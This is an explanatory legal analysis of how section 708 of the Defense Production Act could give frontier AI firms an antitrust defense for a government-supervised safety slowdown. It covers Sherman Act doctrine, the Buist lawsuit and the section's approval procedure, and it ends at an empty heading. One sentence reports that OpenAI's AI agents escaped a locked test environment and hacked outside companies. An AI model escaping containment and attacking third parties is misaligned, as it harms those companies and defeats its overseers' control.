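# Defense Production Act voluntary agreements as an antitrust defense for AI firms

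## Why rival AI firms want protection from antitrust law

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 US statute, lets the President invite competing companies to make an agreement that serves the national defense. A company that follows such an agreement has a defense if anyone later sues it under the antitrust laws, which limit what competitors may agree among themselves. The government has since used the section for arms production, bank lending, oil, shipping, pandemic supplies and, most recently, nuclear fuel and munitions. In 2026 the heads of several frontier AI firms, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, said publicly that the industry should slow down for safety. One of them asked the government for permission to discuss a slowdown with his competitors. Section 708 might supply that permission under existing law.

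### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, taking evidence on the market and weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means the defendants lose once the plaintiff proves that the agreement exists, whatever their reasons for making it.

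Price-fixing among rivals is a per se offense. So is an agreement to limit output, because rivals who all agree to make less can push up the price as surely as rivals who agree on the price. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn such practices as a matter of law because the probability that they harm competition "is so high." *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this passage to AI.

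Both tests require an agreement. A firm that decides alone to hold back a product does not violate section 1, even if its rivals decide the same thing for their own reasons.

The Justice Department can enforce the Sherman Act through civil suits and criminal prosecutions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, and state attorneys general can sue under federal law and their own states' antitrust laws. Private parties whose business or property was injured by the illegal agreement can also sue, and those who win collect three times their actual loss (treble damages) plus attorneys' fees. The private and state suits are harder for AI firms to guard against, because a sympathetic administration can promise not to prosecute but cannot stop a class action by consumers or a suit by the attorney general of a state run by another party.

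### From shared research to a shared pause

Much of what AI firms might do together for safety carries little antitrust risk. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) lists the possibilities: testing one another's models, reporting incidents and near misses, sharing methods and evaluation metrics, pooling computing power, setting technical standards and agreeing to pause. Two firms that share safety research remain free to decide what they build, when they release it and what they charge, so a court would normally apply the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that treatment to qualifying research ventures, and a defendant that loses can limit its liability to the plaintiff's actual loss. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025 without any special exemption, though only on models they had already released.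 Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may explain why they left out unreleased models.

The antitrust risk is low on paper, but AI firms still cooperate little. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes company lawyers who will not clear researchers to call their counterparts at another firm, because the legal analysis depends on the facts of each case and takes time. The article's example is distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of someone else's. US firms want to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. But Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it at all. These accounts should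 be treated with some caution, because firms that dislike cooperating can always blame the law. The article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also hold firms back. Its authors also advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject.

A coordinated pause is an agreement among frontier AI firms to stop or slow the development or release of models under stated conditions. Felstead treats it as the most acute form of the antitrust problem. On its face, competitors are agreeing on when to bring products to market, and a court that saw this as an output restriction would hold it illegal per se. The research statute would not help, because it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

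Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a failed safety test triggers a pause across developers, and finds that firms' legal exposure grows as they commit more firmly. If each firm pauses only when it sees fit, there is no agreement to attack, but the pause will not last because no firm can count on the others. A binding promise, a duty to notify rivals, some means of verification and a penalty for cheating would make it last, but each would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

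Even if a court applied the rule of reason, the firms would have trouble arguing that unrestrained competition in AI is dangerous, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, and the society defended the ban on the ground that price competition would lower the quality of engineering work and endanger the public. The Court called that defense a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so a defendant may try to show that a restraint improves competition but may not argue that competition itself does harm. The case for a pause comes close to the engineers' case because it holds that rivalry makes each firm hurry and that this puts everyone else at risk.

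Felstead concedes that frontier AI may be different in kind, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought anything from the firms. A court might therefore view a pause more favorably if outsiders monitor it and only a failed test can trigger it. Harm to outsiders is not unique to AI, since a badly built bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the harm is the stronger argument, because victims can sue and the profession can correct itself after a bridge collapses, but neither remedy is much use after a catastrophe.

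AI firms could also draw on the NCAA case. The restraint there limited output by capping the number of college football games on television, but the Court declined to condemn it per se because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. The firms could similarly argue that only an agreed pause would give them time to examine a dangerous model without losing ground to a rival. The analogy is imperfect, because AI firms plainly can sell their products without a pause. The NCAA also lost its case, even under the rule of reason.

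The reply might win the firms a hearing, but it is hard to be confident of more than that. The prospect of a hearing may be enough to make a company's general counsel reject cooperation with rivals. Even a lawyer who saw a 50% chance of winning would have good reason to refuse, because Felstead points to years of litigation, treble damages, follow-on class actions and state attorneys general whom federal enforcement policy does not bind.

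### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC gave firms some guidance on these questions in their Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which explained how the agencies analyzed joint projects and set out "safety zones" for those unlikely to harm competition. Felstead reports that the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chair, dissented.

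By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. The research organization RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center and several others asked them to address collaboration on AI security. Some time after July 23, Just Security reported that the agencies had collected these comments but had not issued guidance on AI security.

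New guidelines would offer only limited protection, because an agency's statement about its own enforcement plans does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Similar guidance on cybersecurity did not settle the matter. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed a law in December 2015 providing that such sharing "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws".

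### From Anthropic's essay to the White House accord

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems could design their own successors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the essay as the first explicit call by a frontier lab for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". It wanted several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would only change which company was in front. Felstead replied later that month that, under current law, Anthropic's own lawyers might have good reason to advise against such an agreement.

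Pressure increased in July. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. By the end of the month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios.

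Two senators and two representatives, split evenly between the parties, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23. It would protect companies that share information about listed AI security risks or coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and it would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. The Just Security authors had advised the bill's sponsors.

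On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive made the request for legal permission himself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier firm gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier firms in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
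3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He acknowledged that some forms of coordination between firms would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. In a passage that ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes, he wrote that the government would not have to join the discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

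The request was for a waiver covering conversations about safety, the part of the plan that carries the least antitrust risk. Such a waiver would not obviously cover limits on the rate of progress, which resemble an output restriction. Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, but this matters less for antitrust than for policy, because competitors who agree to go slower are still agreeing to supply less than they would under competition.

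Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably in public on the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. He may well be right about shared testing and safety standards, but the claim is much harder to defend for an agreed speed limit.

Six days later, on September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The case is *Buist v. Anthropic*, with docket number 3:26-cv-10693 according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues ...* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter post whose text ChatGPT wrote. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* places the plaintiffs in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent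 a nationwide class of paying subscribers. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow their development and that slower progress makes the subscriptions less valuable. ABC News reports that they locate most of the coordination in the public exchange of September 12. They also allege that it began to take shape months earlier, according to *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement for AI 'Pacing'* (Eastman, 2026).

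The plaintiffs face difficulties in proving both an agreement and damages. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), courts dismiss complaints that show only parallel behavior by competitors; a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. Here the plaintiffs have an open invitation from one chief executive and favorable answers from three others, which is more evidence than most conspiracy complaints offer. But endorsing an essay is not the same as accepting terms, and the essay set no rate, date or threshold. Damages may be even harder to prove. The plaintiffs would have to show how much better Claude or Gemini would have become without the alleged agreement, and six days is little time for a loss to occur. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

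The plaintiffs do not object to the companies seeking a slowdown by asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, criticized "private self-serving agreements" among the companies. An agreement that the government convened and supervised would address part of that complaint.

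The government took a limited step on September 29, when President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. Each company agreed to implement internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to review the auditors' findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) also lists internal monitoring. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law later, and Trump called it "morally binding".

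Rugaber and colleagues mention no antitrust waiver and no promise by any company to slow down. They describe measures that a company can carry out internally and that therefore need little antitrust protection. The President's signature could not have protected anything more ambitious. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their price program and approved it. The Supreme Court refused to treat that as immunity because the companies had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining approval.

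By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, and outlined a federal law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law requiring firms to slow down would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead had called such a law the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term.

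Without a new law, firms that want to coordinate must rely on existing statutes. Congress passed the DPA in the first months of the Korean War to give the President powers over industry for the national defense, including the power to make companies fill defense orders ahead of other work. Participation under section 708 (50 U.S.C. 4558) is voluntary. The President, or a senior official acting for the President, invites competitors to form an agreement, and the Attorney General must find in writing that no option less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. A company that acts within the agreement, under continuing government supervision, can raise it as a defense to federal and state antitrust claims, including claims by private plaintiffs such as the subscribers in *Buist*. Section 708 does not stop anyone from suing, and the company must prove the defense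 in court.

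## How a voluntary agreement is made and approved

As enacted in 1950, section 708 let the President free companies from antitrust liability for anything they did, or declined to do, at the President's request under a voluntary agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), Congress replaced this blanket immunity in 1975 with a defense that companies must raise in court, and a Senate report said that any exemption must be written in language that "limits and narrows" it. Most of the present procedure also dates from the 1975 changes.

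The procedure is meant to keep companies that have permission to discuss a shortage from using the same meeting to settle prices or divide up customers. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for industrial base policy, described the appeal of voluntary agreements in June 2026, saying they allow munitions suppliers to "communicate and work together, essentially collude", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 708 permits such cooperation only while officials from outside the sponsoring department watch and someone keeps a record.

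The current text of section 708 is in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title and includes amendments from 1991 and 2009. Unlike most of the DPA, the section has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A House bill would renumber the part of the act that contains section 708 but would keep in force the provisions that have no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

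### The threat finding and the sponsor

Under subsection (c)(1), the President must identify conditions that "may pose a direct threat" to the national defense or its preparedness programs before consulting industry, finance, agriculture, labor and other interests about making an agreement. This requirement keeps companies from deciding for themselves when an agreement is needed. The test is not demanding, because the President does not have to declare an emergency or show that harm has occurred, and the word "may" leaves a good deal of room for judgment.

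President Trump made an express finding for munitions on June 11, 2026. His memorandum in the Federal Register (2026) cited limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and parts that take a long time to obtain. The nuclear fuel agreement of 2025 relied on a less explicit finding. The Department of Energy's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025) states that the President "effectively made such a finding" when he signed an executive order on the nuclear industry. A company defending itself in court would much rather cite an express finding than argue that the President made one by implication.

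Subsection (c)(2) lets the President delegate the work, but only to Senate-confirmed officials. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) calls such an official the sponsor in its rules on voluntary agreements. The restriction gives Congress someone it has vetted and can hold responsible. For example, a White House adviser on AI could not sponsor an agreement unless they also held a Senate-confirmed post.

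Section 401 of Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012, already delegates the President's powers under section 708(c) and (d) to the head of every agency that holds any other authority under the order. These officials include the Secretaries of Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and Transportation. They must report their use of the delegated powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

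Trump amended the order twice in 2026. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), a March order, gave the Secretary of Energy a share in powers over domestic energy supplies that the Secretary of Commerce had held. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), a September order with the same title, added the Secretary of the Interior to the energy provisions. Neither order changed sections 401 to 403, which deal with voluntary agreements, so the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security could each sponsor an agreement among AI firms without a new delegation.

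It is less clear whether a secretary could also make the threat finding. The President may delegate "the authority granted" in (c)(1), which arguably includes the finding. FEMA's rules support this reading, since they have the sponsor set out the factual basis for the finding, but the Energy Department's rules assign the finding to the President. For munitions, Trump made the finding himself and delegated the rest to the Secretary of War (the Secretary of Defense's current title) in the same one-page document. Having the President make the finding is safer and takes the White House very little effort.

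A sponsor may not be able to delegate the role to a subordinate. Executive Order 13603 gives agency heads a general power to redelegate, but section 802(c) of the order appears to exclude voluntary agreements from that power. The Energy Department's rules nevertheless allow the Secretary to delegate the role to another Senate-confirmed official in the department.

### Permission to talk to industry

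A sponsor cannot simply call the companies. Subsection (c)(2) imposes two conditions:

- The sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before consulting anyone in industry.
- The sponsor must obtain the Attorney General's approval to hold those consultations. The Attorney General must consult the FTC before giving it.

A department that buys missiles or wants more reactors depends on the companies it would convene, and may care more about supply than about competition. The two conditions on delegation involve the antitrust agencies before the department and its suppliers have settled on a plan. The Attorney General can refuse, but the FTC can only advise. Because the conditions apply to the delegation, they would not seem to bind a President who consulted the companies in person.

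Under FEMA's rules, the request becomes a written proposal that must state the purpose of the agreement, the facts behind the threat finding, the proposed participants and any coordination with other agencies. The sponsor sends it to the Attorney General and FEMA's Administrator. If the Attorney General approves, the sponsor calls the first meeting.

### The rules that must exist first

Subsection (e) also requires the sponsor to issue rules for developing and carrying out agreements. The Attorney General must approve the rules, again after consultation with the FTC's chair. The sponsor must publish a notice of the proposed rules, take public comments, and publish the final version at least thirty days before it takes effect. Interested persons may petition for changes. Without these requirements, a department could write lenient rules for one group of companies and convene them immediately.

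A new sponsor can avoid most of this work by using the rules that FEMA issued in January 1981, *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (44 CFR part 332). They cover the sponsor's proposal, meetings, approvals, record-keeping, withdrawal and public access. Any term of an agreement that conflicts with the rules is void, and every agreement automatically includes the terms they require.

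Other departments can rely on FEMA's rules. Section 403 of Executive Order 13603 directs the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes FEMA, to issue rules under section 708(e), and it allows other agencies to adopt them "to fulfill the rulemaking requirement". The Departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, the Interior and Transportation concurred in the 1981 rules. A sponsor would still be wise to record the adoption in writing, because the order does not make it automatic.

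A sponsor that adopts the rules works under the "direction and control" of FEMA's Administrator, who must approve the sponsor's certification before the Attorney General considers the agreement. The rules are outdated. They do not mention plans of action, the documented methods by which participants carry out an existing agreement, which Congress added to the section in 1991. They still describe the purpose of an agreement as developing preparedness programs and expanding supply "beyond levels needed to meet essential civilian demand", although Congress replaced similar words in the statute with "national defense" in 2009. The statute prevails over the rules, but firms that had agreed to slow down would find the reference to expanding supply awkward to explain to a judge.

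The Energy Department wrote its own rules for the nuclear fuel agreement, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), at 10 CFR part 821. They follow FEMA's rules closely, but cover plans of action, require notice to Congress and give FEMA no role. They apply only to agreements with domestic nuclear energy companies, so the sponsor of an AI agreement could copy them but not use them as they stand.

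The Department of Energy also found a faster way to issue rules. Section 709 of the DPA normally requires at least thirty days for public comment on a regulation, but an agency can waive this requirement for a temporary rule in "urgent and compelling circumstances". The department published an interim rule on August 25, 2025, and the rule took effect on September 24. The department accepted comments during those thirty days, so the comment period did not lengthen the delay that section 708 already required.

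This shortcut carries some legal risk. The waiver in section 709 covers that section's own comment requirement, but section 708(e) separately requires a notice of *proposed* rulemaking. A plaintiff could argue that Energy had no power to skip that notice. Energy would answer that section 709 exempts DPA regulations from the ordinary rulemaking statute and that the public still had thirty days to comment. An AI sponsor that adopted FEMA's rules would avoid this argument.

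### Meetings with the government in the chair

Competitors develop the agreement at meetings that the sponsor or the sponsor's delegate chairs. The Attorney General and the FTC's chair must each attend or send a delegate (subsection (e)(3)). This prevents the companies from negotiating in private and presenting the government with a finished text.

The sponsor must announce the time, place and nature of each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at least seven days ahead. The Department of Energy published one such notice on October 15, 2025, for a meeting on its nuclear agreement. Any interested person may submit written views and may normally attend, although the chair decides who speaks. Customers and smaller competitors can therefore object before the terms are final. They are likely to notice problems that the participants have no reason to mention, such as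 a clause that would shut out a new supplier.

The sponsor can close a meeting, and for AI firms this exception could matter more than the rule that meetings are open. The statute allows closure for the same reasons that federal agencies can close their own meetings (5 U.S.C. 552b(c)). FEMA's rules, which predate that wording, list only three grounds: classified national defense or foreign policy information, information that another statute keeps secret, and trade secrets or confidential commercial information. Even these three would probably cover discussion of an unreleased model or a weakness that hackers could exploit.

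The sponsor must have a full verbatim transcript made of every development meeting, including closed ones, and send it to the Attorney General and the FTC's chair. That transcript would include any discussion of prices between the companies. The resulting agreement goes to both officials and to Congress. The public can inspect the transcript and the agreement, except for material in those three protected categories.

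The sponsor may also set up advisory committees under subsection (d). A federal employee must chair each one, its members must include representatives of the public, and it too must keep a verbatim transcript. These committees generally fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a law on outside groups that advise the government. Subsection (n) exempts the sponsor's consultations with industry and activities under an approved agreement from that law, but only if the companies comply with section 708. This spares the companies a second set of procedures when they work with the sponsor.

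### Certification and the necessity finding

Two officials must act before a drafted agreement takes effect (subsection (f)(1)). The sponsor approves the agreement, certifies in writing that it is necessary for the national defense purpose in (c)(1), and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, then makes the necessity finding and publishes it in the Federal Register.

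In the necessity finding, the Attorney General must conclude that the purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" through an agreement that does less harm to competition or without any agreement. The comparison with a less harmful agreement should lead participants to remove restrictions they do not need. For instance, if AI firms could meet the stated purpose by sharing test results, the Attorney General could not properly approve a joint limit on releases. The comparison with no agreement requires the Attorney General to consider what each company could do alone and what the government could do with its other powers. The word "reasonably" loosens both requirements, so a theoretical alternative that would take years need not count.

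A plan of action needs its own certification and necessity finding. Participants can therefore begin with a broad agreement and add specific measures later, but approval of the broad agreement does not cover those measures. This sequence would suit an AI agreement whose details depended on future test results.

Congress receives a copy of the agreement but does not vote on it, though members can ask questions or change the law. Every official with a veto (the sponsor, the Attorney General and, under the 1981 rules, FEMA's Administrator) is a presidential appointee. The FTC must be consulted but has no veto. The procedure is therefore more likely to stop a careless department than a determined President. The published finding at least gives critics something specific to dispute.

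An approved agreement expires after five years unless the sponsor and the Attorney General renew the certification and the necessity finding immediately before the term ends and publish them, which extends the agreement for another five years. This guards against an agreement continuing after the threat has passed because nobody ended it. Congress lengthened the term from two years to five in 2009.

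| Step | Subsection | Who acts | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat finding | (c)(1) | President | None |
| Consultation with the antitrust agencies | (c)(2)(B) | Sponsor | 10 days before consulting industry |
| Approval to consult industry | (c)(2)(C) | Attorney General, after consulting the FTC | None |
| Rules, if the sponsor does not adopt FEMA's | (e)(1) and (2) | Sponsor, with the Attorney General's approval | 30 days between publication and effect |
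| Development meetings | (e)(3) | Sponsor chairs; Attorney General and FTC chair attend or send delegates | 7 days' public notice |
| Certification and copy to Congress | (f)(1)(A) | Sponsor; FEMA's Administrator also approves under the 1981 rules | None |
| Published necessity finding | (f)(1)(B) | Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chair | None |
| Renewal | (f)(2) | Sponsor and Attorney General | None; due immediately before the 5-year term ends |
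| Meetings to carry out the agreement | (h)(4) to (8) and (11) | Sponsor calls or approves them under the 1981 rules | "Adequate" notice to officials; no fixed number of days |
| Annual reports | (k) and (l) | Attorney General and sponsor, separately | At least one a year from each |

The fixed waiting periods are short. A sponsor that adopts FEMA's rules must wait ten days before the first consultation and give seven days' notice of each development meeting. Most of any delay will come from the steps that have no deadline, which are the Attorney General's two decisions and the companies' agreement on a text.

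### Life under an approved agreement

After approval, the Attorney General and the FTC's chair must monitor the agreement under subsection (g). They check that it serves its stated purpose, that the participants follow the rules and the agreed terms, and that it does not harm competition unnecessarily. Subsection (i) directs each of them to issue any further rules they consider necessary to do this.

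Subsection (h) lists what the sponsor's rules must require of the participants, and FEMA's rules add details. The sponsor must call each meeting or approve it in advance, and must send the antitrust agencies an agenda. A regular federal employee must attend. A temporary consultant does not count, so an industry expert on loan to the government cannot be its only observer. Congress is entitled to written notice of each meeting. The public may attend on much the same terms as before approval. For a closed meeting, the sponsor can publish the notice "within ten days" of the meeting date, which seems to allow publication afterward.

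FEMA's rules exempt a meeting between the sponsor and a single participant from the usual formalities if they only deliver or exchange information and promptly send copies of it to the antitrust agencies and FEMA. An AI firm could use this exemption to give the government sensitive test results without showing them to its rivals.

The participants must keep their records for five years. FEMA's rules extend this to communications about carrying out the agreement, whether among participants or with others in their industry, so a message between two executives about a joint testing schedule would count. The companies must agree in writing to let the sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC's chair inspect and copy everything. Members of the public can request the material from those officials, subject to the same protections for classified information and trade secrets. A general counsel may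 dislike this requirement, because records kept to prove compliance would also be evidence of any departure from the agreement.

The participants must be "reasonably representative" of their industry or of the relevant segment. This guards against a few large companies writing terms that handicap everyone else. An agreement among only the three or four leading AI firms might still meet this requirement if the sponsor defined the segment as frontier development, but smaller developers would have grounds to complain if the terms applied to them.

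The government can change or end the agreement in writing at any time. The Attorney General can do so after consulting the FTC's chair and the sponsor, and the sponsor can do so after consulting both antitrust agencies. Under FEMA's rules, the sponsor must also have the consent of FEMA's Administrator or act at the Administrator's direction. The companies immediately lose protection for anything they do after termination, or outside the new terms after a modification. This power protects the public if an agreement goes wrong, but a new administration could also use it in its first week to cancel a five-year AI safety plan.

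FEMA's rules let a participant withdraw by giving the sponsor written notice, with no minimum notice period. The rules also void any inconsistent term, so a clause binding a company for the full five years would probably be void. Felstead's analysis showed that a coordinated pause lasts only if each firm can count on the others to keep it, but an agreement under section 708 would give the firms an antitrust defense while leaving each free to withdraw. The participants could still agree on verification, so that no firm could leave secretly.

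Congress receives two kinds of annual report. Under subsection (k), the Attorney General and the FTC each study whether the use of section 708 is reducing competition, strengthening monopolies or hurting small businesses, and the Attorney General reports the results to Congress and the President. Under subsection (l), the sponsor reports on each agreement in force and what it has contributed to the national defense. The Attorney General's report on possible harms is useful because a sponsor has a reason to describe its own agreement as a success.

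Outsiders can also sue over secrecy under subsection (m), which allows the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to order the release of improperly withheld transcripts and other records, and to block the closing of meetings. The judge decides the matter afresh, may read the disputed records in private, and requires the government to justify the secrecy. Section 708 creates no similar suit to challenge the threat finding or the finding that the agreement is necessary.

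### The shortcut after an attack or disaster

In 2009 Congress added a faster procedure for when an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". Under subsection (c)(3), the President must determine that a specific agreement or plan of action is necessary to meet national defense requirements resulting from that event. The President cannot delegate this determination, which makes it harder for a department to treat an ordinary shortage as a disaster.

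The sponsor may then skip the ten-day consultation with the Attorney General and the FTC. Rules and meeting notices need only be published "as soon as is practicable under the circumstances", rather than on the usual thirty-day and seven-day schedules. The other safeguards still apply, including the Attorney General's approval to consult industry and the certification and necessity finding for the agreement.

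The shortcut saves a few weeks at most, and it is available only after damage has occurred. If an AI-assisted cyberattack disabled part of the power grid, the President could use the shortcut to bring AI firms and utilities together to repair the grid. Firms that wanted to slow development to prevent the first such attack would have to follow the ordinary procedure.

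## What the defense protects in court and what it leaves exposed

A company that completes the whole procedure gets one protection against antitrust claims, the defense in section 708(j). Under section 708(a), as codified in the U.S. Code, nothing else in the DPA gives anyone immunity from the antitrust laws or a defense to an antitrust suit. Section 707 protects companies from damages for obeying a DPA rule or order, even one that a court later finds invalid, but because of section 708(a), it does not appear to help a company accused of conspiring with its rivals.

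The defense covers claims under the main federal antitrust statutes, including the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition. It also covers claims under "any similar law of any State", including suits by state attorneys general. It is available to "any person" in civil and criminal cases, so executives can use it as well as companies.

### What a defendant must prove

Under subsection (j)(3), the defendant has the burden of proof. For conduct under an approved agreement or plan of action, it must show that:

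1. The President initiated the agreement.
2. The government approved the agreement, and any plan of action, in accordance with section 708.
3. The defendant acted to carry out the agreement or plan.
4. The defendant complied with section 708 and the rules issued under it.
5. The defendant kept to the terms, and its action was "specified in, or was within the scope of" the approved text.
6. The President or the sponsor authorized the agreement or plan and actively supervised it.

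The first element could cause trouble for AI firms, because Anthropic's chief executive publicly asked for permission to talk before any official offered it. Plaintiffs could argue that the companies therefore initiated any agreement that followed. A court would probably look at who opened the formal process, since otherwise an industry would lose the defense by asking for help. The sponsor's written proposal under FEMA's rules would be good evidence of who opened it. The defense would be harder to establish if the companies had drafted the text together and the sponsor had adopted it unchanged.

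A company can also lose the defense through an official's mistake, because the second element covers the official steps. If the Attorney General never published the necessity finding, the government did not approve the agreement in accordance with section 708, and every participant would be exposed. Company lawyers therefore have reason to check that officials completed these steps. A sponsor's late report to Congress, however, should not count against a participant, because the fourth element concerns only the defendant's own compliance.

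Congress did not define active supervision, but courts had already used the phrase in cases about states that let private businesses restrict competition. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the Supreme Court held that state officials must have and use the power to review particular anticompetitive acts. If courts read section 708 the same way, a sponsor who approves a plan and then ignores it would leave the participants without a defense. A company cannot force an official to pay attention, but it can send regular reports, ask for written decisions, and stop coordinating if nobody answers.

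Companies that are still negotiating need only show that they were developing an agreement the President had initiated and that they followed the statute and the rules. The agreement need not have been approved, so the defense should still apply if the talks fail. The supervision requirement has no exception for talks, even though there is not yet an agreement to supervise, but a court would probably accept that a sponsor who chairs the meetings is supervising them.

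### From good faith to bad purpose

The 1975 version of the defense, which replaced the original immunity, required defendants to show they had acted in good faith. A Ford White House paper in the Ford Library describes this as an explicit test. The test addressed the risk that a company might follow every rule while using the agreement to hurt a competitor, but it also made the defense depend on what a judge or jury thought of the company's motives.

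Congress removed the test in the Defense Production Act Extension and Amendments of 1991. A House committee report called the test "unique, vague and unreasonably difficult" (quoted in Toto, Sigillito and Gidley, *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements*, 2020). But the same amendments added several conditions.

| | 1975 wording | 1991 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the agreement | Any voluntary agreement under section 708 | One that the President initiated |
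| Defendant's motive | Defendant must have acted in good faith | Defense fails if the other side shows a purpose of violating antitrust law |
| Compliance with the section and rules | "Fully complied" | "Complied" |
| Link to the agreement | Defendant acted in accordance with its terms | The same, and the action was specified in or within the scope of the approved text |
| Government supervision | Not a condition of the defense | President or sponsor must have authorized and actively supervised |
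| Burden of proof | Not stated in subsection (j) | Expressly on the defendant |

Toto and colleagues, lawyers at White & Case, consider the current defense, which dates from 1991, stronger than the 1975 version. It is stronger for a company whose internal emails cast doubt on its good faith, but weaker for one whose sponsor has stopped supervising the agreement, because good faith cannot make up for missing supervision.

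Under subsection (j)(4), a company loses the defense if it acted with a bad purpose. The Congressional Research Service lists the absence of such a purpose among the things a company must show. The statute's wording suggests instead that the opposing party must prove the purpose, because the exception applies only if "the person against whom the defense is asserted shows" it. In a private suit, that person is the plaintiff.

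It is less clear what the plaintiff has to show. If any intention to restrict competition were enough, the exception would eliminate the defense, since companies seek protection under section 708 because they intend to do things that might restrict competition. Toto and colleagues suggest that the exception applies to actions taken solely to violate the antitrust laws and outside the approved agreement. But "solely" is their word, not the statute's, and conduct outside the agreement would have no defense anyway. The exception more plausibly applies when a company uses an approved activity as cover for something it knows to be illegal.

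If an AI firm delays its share of a joint safety test, as the plan allows, and an executive writes that the delay will keep prices up until spring, a plaintiff could use the message to argue that the firm was using the plan to fix prices. If the executive wrote only that the plan would slow everyone down, the message would be weaker evidence, particularly if slowing down was the approved purpose.

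### Why a defense costs more than an immunity

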